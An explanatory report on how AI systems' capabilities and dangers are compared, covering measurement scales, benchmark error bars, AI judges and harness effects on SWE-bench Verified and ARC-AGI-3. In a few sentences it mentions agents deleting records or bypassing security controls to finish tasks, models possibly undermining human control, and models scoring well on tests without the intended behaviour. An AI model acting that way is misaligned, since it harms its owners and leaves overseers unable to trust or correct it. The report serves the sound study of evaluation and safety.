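# Comparing AI systems' capabilities and dangers: existing methods, their limits and the research needed

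## What would a scientific comparison of two AI systems require?

Comparing two AI systems means finding out which can do more, which is more likely to cause harm, and by how much. Most of these systems run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and other data and can then answer questions, write software or carry out tasks on a computer. Buyers compare systems to choose a product, while developers and regulators also compare them to decide what is safe to release. Evidence for decisions about safety is harder to get.

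Suppose a company sells one model and has just finished training a stronger one. Customers have used the older model for a year without a serious incident. The company has both models' scores on tests of biology, programming and computer security, and counts of how often each broke its rules in staged situations. It has to decide whether the older model's safeguards are enough for the new one. To do that, it needs to know whether the new model is more dangerous and, if so, whether the extra danger is enough to justify not releasing it.

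Such decisions were pressing in autumn 2026. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a wave of incidents in which models misbehaved. Yet Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Developers publish results on tests of whether their models behave as intended, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests.

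### Order, size and limits

"The new model is more dangerous" is a claim about order, "it is twice as dangerous" is a claim about size, and "it is too dangerous to release with these safeguards" is a claim that the model exceeds a limit. The company in the example needs to settle the third claim. Knowing which model is more dangerous is not enough, because both may be well below the limit or both above it.

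The kind of scale a set of numbers forms determines which of these claims they can support. The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the usual classification of scales in 1946, and it is easiest to explain with temperature.

When an unmarked, sealed glass tube of liquid is placed in a cup of tea, the liquid climbs higher the hotter the tea is. The tube can therefore only rank cups by temperature, which makes its scale ordinal. We could label three cups, from coolest to hottest, 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 2 and 50. Both labellings would be equally correct, so subtracting or averaging the labels makes no sense.

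On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the thing measured. In Celsius, for example, the rise from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the rise from 20 to 30. But the zero point of Celsius is a convention, so 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 68 and 50. The conversion preserves the proportions between differences (both ten-degree rises become 18-degree rises) but not the ratios between temperatures. A ratio scale also has a true zero. Kelvin is a ratio scale because its zero is the lowest possible temperature. The two temperatures are about 293 and 283 in kelvins, so the higher is about 3.5% above the lower.

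| Claim | Example | Scale it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The new model is better at finding software flaws than the old one | Ordinal |
| Size, as a difference | This year's improvement was as large as last year's | Interval |
| Size, as a ratio | The new model is twice as capable | Ratio |
| Limit | The new model is capable enough to need stronger safeguards | Ordinal, with the limit marked on the same scale |

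To meet the seemingly modest requirement in the last row, someone has to put the mark in the right place. Doctors can treat 38 °C as a sign of fever because long experience has linked that reading to illness, a link that a more precise thermometer would not have established.

The standard instrument in AI is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers give to many systems. The result is usually the percentage of items (single questions or tasks) that a system gets right. This percentage has equal steps and a true zero as a count of correct answers, but it may not even be ordinal as a measure of ability, because the mix of questions can change which system ranks higher. Suppose system A answers 90% of algebra questions and 50% of geometry questions correctly, while system B answers 70% and 75%. B leads by 72.5% to 70% on a test with equal numbers of each, but A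 leads by 80% to about 71% on a test that is three-quarters algebra.

*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a cup of tea. Someone without a theory of heat dips eight indicators into it, among them tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and a hand, and notes which react. Five do, so the tea has "a temperature of 62.5%". The figure does correlate with temperature, because hotter tea would set off more of the indicators. But a different collection of indicators would give a different figure, and nobody could say what 70% would mean. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the way people measure AI systems determines how they can compare them and which quantitative risk tools they can soundly use.

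### Capability and propensity

An AI system is a trained model together with the instructions, tools, software and safeguards through which people use it. The model and the system can behave quite differently. For example, a model may be able to write harmful instructions that the product around it filters out. Voudouris and colleagues compare this to a fragile glass in a protective box. The box does not make the glass less fragile, and a hard enough shake will still break it. A tester may have good reason to examine either the model or the whole system, but has to state which. Testing one company's bare model against another company's filtered product does not compare like with like.

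Capability is what a system can do when someone sets it up and prompts it to do it. Propensity is what a system tends to do in a given kind of situation, whether or not anyone asked for it. Voudouris and colleagues express both as p(v | π, θ), the probability of a behaviour v given the features π of the situation and the properties θ of the system. To measure a capability, the tester holds the system fixed, varies features that make the task harder, and records how the probability of success falls. To measure a propensity, the tester varies features that make the behaviour more or less tempting, such as a hint that nobody is watching. Confusing the two often leads people to misread test results. If a system never writes malicious code during a test, it may be unable to, or it may be able to but tend not to.

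A comparison measured this way has units. Suppose system A multiplies two numbers correctly more than half the time until they reach 12 digits each, and system B until they reach 8. A leads by four digits, regardless of which other systems took the test. But digits need not form an interval scale of difficulty. Long multiplication takes 64 single-digit products for two 8-digit numbers and 144 for two 12-digit numbers, so each added digit adds more work than the one before.

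For most abilities that matter, no one knows the counterpart of digits. Voudouris and colleagues concede that researchers cannot yet say which features of a mathematical problem or a hacking task make it hard for a language model. They find some encouragement in early thermometry, which made progress with a mistaken theory of heat because its practitioners stated their assumptions and could correct them. Their standard is stricter than some decisions require. A bank that wants the better system for its customers' queries can draw a large random sample of those queries and count the good answers, because it only needs to know the average over that mix of questions. The company with the new model has a harder task, because it has to judge situations it has not sampled, including some it could not safely stage.

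### Danger

Danger, or risk, is the likelihood and size of the harm a system would cause or enable under stated conditions of use. It depends on capability, safeguards, access and the system's tendencies, so a less capable system can be more dangerous than a more capable one.

Suppose a thousand people try to use each of two models to break into a company's computers. Model A is more capable, and 40% of the people it helps succeed, compared with 5% for model B. But A's developer offers it only through its own servers, where filters stop 99% of these people, so ten get help and four succeed. B's developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can run a copy and remove the safeguards. All thousand get help and 50 succeed. The weaker model therefore leads to over twelve times as many break-ins. If thieves then copied A's weights and shared them,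 400 of the same thousand people would succeed with it. A ranking of models by danger holds only under particular conditions, and readers can't check it unless they know those conditions.

The example leaves out harm that no user intends. Many systems now work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision, and an agent may delete records or bypass a security control to finish an ordinary job. The agent's propensities affect how often this happens, while the amount of damage depends on what the agent can do and which accounts and machines its owner has let it use.

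### Reliability, reproducibility and construct validity

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kg, then 74, then 67 for the same person within a minute is unreliable. Reliability is a particular problem when testing language models because they usually generate text partly at random, so a model can answer a question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next.

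A result is reproducible if another team can get it by following the published procedure. Other teams can't reproduce an AI system's score if it is published without the test setup, which is everything around the model during the test: instructions, tools, software, number of attempts and computing budget.

Construct validity is whether a test measures the ability or tendency it is said to measure. In a primary school, children with bigger feet do better at arithmetic because they are older. Shoe size can be measured very reliably, and across the whole school it would rank pupils' arithmetic tolerably well, but it would be useless within one class, where pupils are about the same age. Similarly, a benchmark might separate this year's models from those of three years ago, which are worse at nearly everything, but still rank two close rivals in the wrong order. Doubts about the construct validity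 of benchmarks are widespread. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* reports that a review of 445 benchmarks found many with unclear definitions or weak analysis.

### Calls for a science of evaluation

Researchers have complained for some years that AI testing lacks this groundwork. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and other dangerous behaviour, made the complaint early, in *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024). "Evals" is the field's word for such tests. By January 2024 developers had begun to tie safety decisions to test results, and Apollo foresaw that a company facing large losses from a decision against release might contest it in court. The tests of the time would have been easy to challenge. Google had just reported that its Gemini Ultra model beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, using a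 new way of prompting the model. When both models instead answered each question 32 times and gave the majority answer, GPT-4 came out ahead. Within days Microsoft used another prompting technique to get a score from GPT-4 just above Gemini Ultra's. The order of the two models depended on elicitation, the effort testers make to get a system's best performance.

Apollo Research called for AI testing to mature as aviation did, from early experiments through informal norms to enforceable standards backed by statistics. Testers could then state how much of the range of possible inputs they had covered, get the same result on a rerun, and give guarantees of the form "less than 1 in 10,000 under normal use". Supporting that guarantee with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 30,000 independent trials, all typical of normal use, without a single failure. Apollo presented its post as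 a call for action and left the methods to later work.

*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) was written by researchers at universities and at developers including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic. They focus more on how products perform when people use them than on the most a model can do. They report that fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI up to December 2023 considered how people interact with the systems. They call for tests that are relevant to real use, measures that testers revise based on what happens after release, and institutions with the money to do the work. Their model for revision is car safety. The industry first blamed drivers, then regulators focused on how well a car protects its occupants, and European rules later added pedestrians and cyclists. Each revision improved the measure, but old and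 new ratings no longer described the same thing.

Weidinger and colleagues and Voudouris and colleagues take somewhat different approaches. Real use mixes many influences, while an experiment that varies one feature at a time may not resemble anything a customer does. The company with the new model can use both. The controlled experiment helps it reason about situations that have not yet arisen, and experience with real users would show whether that reasoning was sound.

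The complaint was still current in the autumn of 2026. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) profiled Moritz Hardt, who has written a new book on benchmarks and considers them fundamentally broken but fixable. A month earlier, Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Flying blind into the AI age*, had called for better tools for measuring the safety of advanced AI. According to a summary by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where both work, they argue that existing instruments cannot show whether AI is slipping out of human control, and that improving them offers a realistic way to rein in both AI and the companies that own it. Reining them in also requires more than better instruments. In the history of car safety that Weidinger and colleagues tell, the campaigner Ralph Nader gave much of the credit to government standards that an agency actively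 enforced.

*Maike Osborne*, a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website, is more specific about the form a safety claim should take. Osborne writes that people now make weighty decisions based on single figures from fixed benchmarks, with no account of how uncertain the figures are or when they stop holding. A useful claim would state its assumptions and be open to audit. It would be calibrated, so that things given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. It would also have an expiry date, because developers keep updating the systems it describes. If the company in the example gave its new model an extra tool a month after release, it would be selling a different AI system from the one it had compared.

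## When is a difference between two scores more than chance?

Suppose the company gives both its models the same 500 programming questions. The old model, A, gets 400 right (80%) and the new one, B, gets 415 (83%). Before concluding that B is better, the company needs to know how often two equally good models would show a gap that large.

### The standard error of a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool, as a pollster treats a thousand voters as a sample of the electorate. A different 500 items would have given a slightly different score, and the standard error is the typical size of that variation. For a system that gets a share p of n items right, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 1.79 percentage points for A and 1.68 for B. In about 95 samples out of 100, the score falls within 1.96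 standard errors of what the system would get on the whole pool, so A's 80% has a margin of about 3.5 points either way.

If A and B had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the gap between them would be √(1.79² + 1.68²), or about 2.45 points. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives z. By convention, researchers treat a gap as more than chance when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens only 5% of the time when two systems are equally good. B's lead gives a z of about 1.2, well below the threshold.

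But that calculation ignores that A and B answered the same questions. Suppose both were right on 380 questions and both wrong on 65, while only B was right on 35 and only A on 20. Each question counts as +1 if only B got it right, −1 if only A did and 0 otherwise. These 500 values have a variance of 55/500 − 0.03², or about 0.109, so the standard error of their average is √(0.109/500), or about 1.48 points, and z is now about 2.0. The gap is still three points, but questions that both models got right or both got wrong no longer add noise.

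A paired comparison requires each system's result on every item, which a published percentage doesn't include. Without those results, the standard error of one model's score can serve as an estimate, because Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found across more than 100,000 pairs of models that the paired standard error is usually close to it. Here that estimate is 1.8 points, which gives a z of about 1.7.

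Even a z of 2.0 is weak evidence. A company that compared 20 pairs of equally good models would expect one pair to show a significant difference at the 5% level by chance. If B really were three points better, a 500-question test would detect the difference only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 950 questions. Miller gets 969 from similar assumptions and suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000.

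### Items that belong together

These formulas assume that scores on different questions are independent. Scores on questions about the same passage are correlated, because a model that misinterprets the passage may get them all wrong. When Miller accounted for this correlation on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, the standard error tripled.

If each source supplies m items, and items from the same source have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of roughly √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Suppose the company's 500 questions consisted of ten on each of 50 programs, and the differences between A and B had a correlation of 0.1 within a program. The standard error would rise from 1.48 to about 2.0 points, and z would fall to 1.5.

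In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured how much less precise a score is when the test problems come from few sources. One test was GSM-Symbolic, which fills in templates of school maths problems with different details. When Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from 100 templates, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The effect was much milder on SWE-bench Verified, where systems fix real faults in 12 collections of Python code. There, 40 tasks from two collections gave about as precise a score as 26 tasks chosen at random. Qiu could predict the typical loss of precision for new systems from the published results of ten others, so testers can often allow for it before they start.

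### These items or all items of the kind?

Because models' answers vary randomly, B might get 415 questions right today and 409 tomorrow. Wang finds that in paired comparisons, this noise between runs is usually larger than the noise from sampling the questions. Testers can reduce the noise between runs by having each model answer every question several times and averaging the results. Miller warns against turning down the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. Doing so changes the behaviour being tested, and it can make questions differ more from one another, because a question the model used to get right 60% of the time may become one it always gets right.

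Averaging scores over repeated runs doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test items. Whether that uncertainty matters depends on whether a claim is about the exact items in the test or the wider pool of similar items. This distinction is central to *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), statistical guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in February 2026. In announcing the report, NIST called performance on the exact items "benchmark accuracy" and performance across the wider pool "generalized accuracy".

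Suppose two-thirds of the paired variance in the company's test comes from randomness between runs. The standard error of the gap, in percentage points, would then be:

| Answers per question from each model | Claim about these 500 questions | Claim about all such questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.21 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.93 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.85 |

A regulator with a fixed list of requests that no system may fulfil could use the middle column. The company needs the last column, because its customers will ask other questions. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents working at a computer's command line, for basing its error bars only on variation between runs.

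NIST also demonstrates the generalized linear mixed model, which uses all the results at once to estimate each system's ability and each item's difficulty. It is closely related to item response theory, which helps when combining several tests. In NIST's analysis of 22 models on three benchmarks, the method often gave narrower margins of error than simple averages, but it requires more assumptions about the data. It can also expose odd items. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels bore little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. A companion draft, AI 800-2, proposes voluntary practices for planning, running and reporting such tests, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

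### The dispute over small tests

Tasks for agents are expensive to write and run, so tests of agents often have few of them. Terminal-Bench has fewer than 100, and MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning engineering, has 75. Miller's margins of error rest on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) replied in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this approximation fails on tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

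Bowyer and colleagues' clearest example is an agent that completes 20 tasks out of 20. Miller's formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the agent could never fail. The Wilson interval gives a range of 84% to 100% for the true success rate, and a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely gives almost the same range. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated tests with 100 items and found that bell-curve intervals meant to contain the true success rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time.

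The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Miller recommended the bell-curve method for tests with many questions and Bowyer and colleagues accept it for tests with thousands. The main simulations by Bowyer and colleagues somewhat favoured the Bayesian method, because they drew true success rates from the distribution it assumes. When they changed that distribution, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the bell-curve ones. The better intervals take a few lines of code, so there is little reason to avoid them on small tests.

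The choice of method makes some difference even with the company's 500 questions, because A and B score differently on only 55 of them. If the models were equally good, each of the 55 would be equally likely to favor A or B, and a split at least as uneven as 35 to 20 would occur about 6% of the time. The bell curve gives about 4%. These results fall on opposite sides of the 5% threshold, which is a good reason not to base a release decision on that threshold.

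A small test gives little information, whatever formula is used to analyse it. If one agent completes 30 of 50 tasks and another completes 35 of a different 50, the ten-point gap has a standard error of about 9.5 points. Wang allows an exception for a system that solves an important open problem, since nobody would attribute even one such success to a lucky guess. By contrast, it may take thousands of trials to observe even one very rare failure.

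### Graders who disagree

A program can check whether code runs correctly, but deciding whether an essay is good or a refusal is adequate requires judgment. Increasingly, another language model, called an "AI judge", does this grading.

Raw agreement between graders can be misleading because graders can agree by chance. If two graders each passed 90% of answers at random, they would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, the usual statistic for two fixed graders, measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieved. Two graders with these pass rates who agree on 91% of answers have achieved half of it, so their kappa is 0.5. In Caban's *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), 26 of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents reported no agreement statistic corrected for chance. Caban chose the papers partly to illustrate known problems, so the share across the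 field could be lower.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured how much the choice of judge affects scores on AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three AI judges rated 141 answers from four models. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score, and their disagreements over particular answers for another 16.7%. In this test and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that allowed for the choice of judge and prompt. Adding more answers makes this worse, because the usual margin of error shrinks but still reflects only one judge's opinion.

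Comparing two systems' scores cancels out any judge bias that affects both equally. A harsh judge who takes five points off both A and B leaves the gap between them unchanged, but a judge who likes A's style shifts the gap in A's favor.

### Generalizability theory

Testers can measure these effects with generalizability theory, which educational researchers developed for exams marked by several examiners. A tester first runs a pilot in which every system attempts every item more than once and several judges grade each attempt. The pilot shows how much of the variance in scores comes from real differences between systems, how much from systems being unusually strong or weak on particular items, how much from judges favouring particular systems, and how much from everything else. The systems need repeated attempts because, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* explains, a tester who sees only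 one attempt per item can't distinguish a system's specific weakness on that item from bad luck.

With one grading of each answer by each judge, the error variance in a comparison is

(system-by-item variance ÷ items) + (system-by-judge variance ÷ judges) + (remaining variance ÷ (items × judges)).

Reliability, or the generalizability coefficient, is the variance between systems divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. In a small example from *Introduction to Generalizability Theory Slides* (2025), by the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), the true differences have a variance of 0.25 and the error has a variance of 0.09, so reliability is 0.25/0.34, or 0.74.

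The same formula tells a tester how large a test to build. Suppose a pilot on a 100-point scale finds variances of 16 between systems, 600 for system-by-item, 4 for system-by-judge and 1,200 for the rest:

| Design | Error variance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, 1 judge | 5.8 | 0.73 |
| 300 items, 3 judges | 4.7 | 0.77 |
| Unlimited items, 1 judge | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 items, 3 judges | 2.3 | 0.87 |

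Three judges grading 300 items do better than one judge grading 1,000, with fewer gradings in total. A single judge cannot get past 0.80 however many items it grades, because adding items does not reduce its favouritism. Asking the same judge again doesn't help either. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) points out that consistency between repeated runs supports conclusions only about that judge with that prompt.

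In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) found such ceilings on reliability in 350,000 gradings by AI judges. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation tasks, a single current judge scoring answers from 0 to 5 could not quite reach a reliability of 0.8 however many items it graded, while five judges could reach it with 30 items. When Anand added a weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate to the pool, 25 judges were needed. A reliability figure therefore means little unless the tester says which judges it covers. It also depends on which systems are tested, because systems of similar ability differ less than a mix of old and new ones.

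Anand almost removed the ceiling by asking the judges which of two answers was better instead of asking for a score, but tested this on only 11 systems. Comparing answers also introduced a bias, because a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Testers can cancel out this bias on average by showing each pair in both orders.

Many published improvements are smaller than this noise. With one judge and Anand's scoring rubric, two systems had to differ by 0.54 points on the 0–5 scale for MT-Bench to distinguish them reliably. All 17 MT-Bench improvements that Anand recovered from papers were smaller, with a median of 0.17. Some may well be real, but we can't tell from these scores alone. Readers often can't check whether a reported improvement exceeds the noise. Among papers that compared systems using AI judges, Anand estimates that 46% to 67% reported any uncertainty,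 and only about a fifth said whether they had repeated the evaluation.

### Precise scores on the wrong test

Like shoe size in the school example, a score can be very reliable and still mislead. If testers always showed B's answer first, the judges' shared preference for first answers would give B a lead that held up across judges, items and runs. Truong and Koyejo warn in *AI Measurement Science*, the textbook that contains the Stanford chapter, that reliability analysis can miss this kind of bias. Faulty tasks can also make a reliable score misleading. Caban cites a review of agent benchmarks in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline-booking tasks. Running those tasks a thousand times would measure that pass rate more precisely but wouldn't fix the tasks.

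A larger sample also cannot make a test relevant. If the company used 50,000 programming questions instead of 500, the standard error of the gap between A and B would fall to about 0.15 points, but the company would still not know which model was more likely to help someone break into a computer.

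## Were the systems tested under equal conditions?

The company's models A and B answered the same 500 questions under the same conditions, but readers can rarely assume that published scores come from matching conditions. If B could run its programs and correct them before answering, while A had to get each one right the first time, the three-point gap would partly reflect B's access to tools. A score measures how a model performs in a particular test setup, so two scores give a fair comparison of the models only if the setups match or if someone has shown that the differences don't matter.

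Test setups differ in many ways besides tools. One tester's instructions may tell the model to check its work, while another's may not specify the answer's format. Testers also count attempts differently. A model with a 30% chance of solving a task has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts, so a tester who counts any success reports a far higher score than one who averages the five. Testers can also choose how long most current models reason before answering, and longer reasoning usually costs more. Some testers leave out test items that won't run on their computers.

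The same model can vary with the company that hosts it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* warns that some hosts serve a model in a weaker form, for example because they have compressed its weights. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments (counting the European Union as one), issued this guidance in July 2026. Results can also depend on who runs the test. A developer knows its model's best settings and wants a high score, while an outsider may miss a setting that the developer's own products use.

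### SWE-bench Verified

For about 18 months SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing real faults in open-source Python code, was a standard measure of programming ability. In each of its 500 tasks, the model changes the code to fix a described fault, and a set of tests that it can't see checks the result. Nearly every leading developer published scores, but their methods differed from one another and often from one release to the next:

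| Models | Tasks used | Other features of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | Command line, file editor and planning tool |
| Claude 4 | 500 | No planning tool, reasoning turned off |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 500 | Reasoning turned on, average of 25 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 500 | Maximum reasoning, average of 5 attempts |
| OpenAI's models from o3-mini onwards | 477 | Average of 4 attempts |
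| Gemini 3 | 500 | Command line, file tool and submission tool, average of 10 attempts |

The number of attempts matters least here, because averaging 25 attempts instead of 5 makes a score steadier without tending to raise it. Turning reasoning on can raise the score, and leaving out tasks can raise or lower it. A model that solves 382 of 477 tasks scores 80.1%, but on all 500 it could score anything from 76.4% to 81.0%, depending on the 23 tasks it didn't attempt. That 4.6-point range is wide compared with the progress people were using the test to track. The best published score rose only 6 points, from 74.9% to 80.9%, in the six months before February 2026.

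Independent testers had to make similar choices. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests, gives results on its *SWE-bench Verified* page for the 484 tasks that work on its computers. According to the page, Epoch AI also substantially upgraded the software around the models in February 2026, so its older and newer results may differ for that reason too.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers remove faulty tasks from an older benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it. Engineers re-examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six reviewing each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Some of the hidden tests rejected correct work. In one task, the tests required a function called "get_annotation",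 a name the description never mentioned. Other tests checked for things the description never requested, such as fixes for two other bugs.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI examined only tasks that a strong model had trouble with. It amounts to 82 tasks, about 16% of the 500. If those tasks were impossible to pass from the description alone, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time.

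A model can get past that ceiling if its training data revealed what the hidden tests require. OpenAI noticed that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the software's release notes during training. This is called contamination, which means that a model's training data included test items, their answers or material that gives the answers away. Contamination is hard to avoid when a benchmark consists of public code that developers also use for training.

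To find out how widespread the problem was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced some original fixes or details of the task text. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identification number. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks. The exercise shows that all three models had seen some of the material, but not how many points each gained from it, so nobody can correct the scores to get a fair ranking.

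The early results are still informative, since a few omitted tasks can't explain a rise of tens of points. They could, however, explain small gaps between the top scores. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which its questioning had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. It later audited that benchmark and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

### ARC-AGI-3

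ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals players have to work out for themselves. The score reflects how many levels a system completes and how many moves it needs compared with people. Contamination is less of a concern because ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, keeps some of the games unpublished for official testing, and the dispute has instead been about memory.

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games when run in ARC Prize's own test software. That software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of the history when it grew too long. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but not its earlier reasoning, so it had to work out much of the game again each turn. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping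 the reasoning and summarising old history instead of deleting it raised the score to 38.3%, while the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

Outside researchers Zeng, Wang and colleagues went much further. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* describes software that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game and use it to plan. With this software, Sol scored 95.35% on the public games. Part of that score comes from a generous rule under which the researchers reran any game where Sol scored below 80, with more reasoning, and kept the higher result. Under such a rule, a system that solves each game half the time would average 75% even if the extra reasoning didn't help. But repeat attempts alone are unlikely to explain a rise from 13% to 95%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%,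 so whether Sol outscored the average tester depended on the software around it.

By the end of the year, ARC Prize was running leading models in two setups. In the standard one, every model gets the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the adapted one, a model can use its developer's own features for preserving reasoning and summarising long histories. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the December scores for three of the models below, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives those for the fourth, GPT-6 Astra:

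| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | No figure given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the standard setup, Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points. Astra scored 100% in the adapted setup, so Fable could at best tie it there. Comparing that 100% with Fable's 81.2% in the standard setup mixes results from two different tests. The three models with both scores rank in the same order in each setup, but the gap between first and last shrinks from 20.5 points to 2.5 in the adapted one. Much of that shrinkage occurs because all three score close to the maximum there.

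OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, put the 99.9% among its headline results. ARC Prize published both figures the same day, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out. A reader who compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% Sol scored on the unpublished games in July would credit the new model with a 92-point gain. In the standard setup, the gain was about 55 points, which is still very large.

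Purpose-built software can also help a weaker model outscore a stronger one. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56% on the public leaderboard of an ARC-AGI-3 competition, which is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's score in the standard setup. The system used a freely available model, compressed to run on a single graphics card without internet access. But the competition had its own rules and computing limits, and Frieder designed the system for these games, so the two scores do not show which model is more capable.

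### The same setup for all or the best setup for each

Suppose an office wants to hire the faster of two typists. One learned on an English keyboard and the other on a French one, which has several letters in different places. If both take the test on an English keyboard, the office learns who is faster on that keyboard. If each brings their own, it learns how fast each can type on the keyboard they know. The office needs the first test if it will never buy a French keyboard, and the second if it will buy whichever keyboard the new typist prefers.

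ARC Prize draws the same distinction between its two setups. The standard setup compares models through the same minimal interface, and the adapted one shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize defends the standard setup partly by arguing that a truly general intelligence should be able to cope with it. OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings in its products, because its models learned to work with those settings and customers use them too. The disagreement is partly about what ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to measure. If that includes deciding what to remember, software that does this for the model invalidates the test. But if this is routine bookkeeping that any real product would handle, testing the model without such software makes it look worse than it is.

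A shared setup will always suit some models better than others. When OpenAI claimed in July that its two settings put Sol ahead of Anthropic's Opus 5, The Decoder reported, part of the argument was over whether ARC Prize had used an older kind of interface that lacked features Claude's interface had. If each model is instead tested in its best setup, there is no clear point at which to stop improving that setup, as Sol's rise from 38% to 95% shows, so the comparison also measures how much work each team put in.

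The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says testers should always grade answers by the same rules. How far they standardise instructions and settings should depend on the purpose of the test, because a prompt poorly suited to a model reveals little about what that model can do.

A buyer should therefore look for results from a setup close to the one they will use. The most convincing evidence that one model is generally better than another is a lead in both kinds of test. A company deciding whether to release a model has to consider the best setup anyone could build around it, because testing a dangerous ability in a poor setup makes the model look safer than it is.

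### Scores at different budgets

Two testers who use the same tools and instructions can still get different scores if they spend different amounts per task. Suppose one model solves 50% of tasks at $1 each and 60% at $10 each, while another solves 40% and 75%. The first model is better at $1 per task and the second at $10. Testing at only one of these budgets would not show this, so testers increasingly report a curve of scores against cost. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, for example, connects each model's results at different levels of reasoning.

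The results that ARC Prize published for GPT-6 Astra show why the horizontal axis needs care:

| Reasoning level | Standard setup: score | Total cost | Adapted setup: score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
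| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

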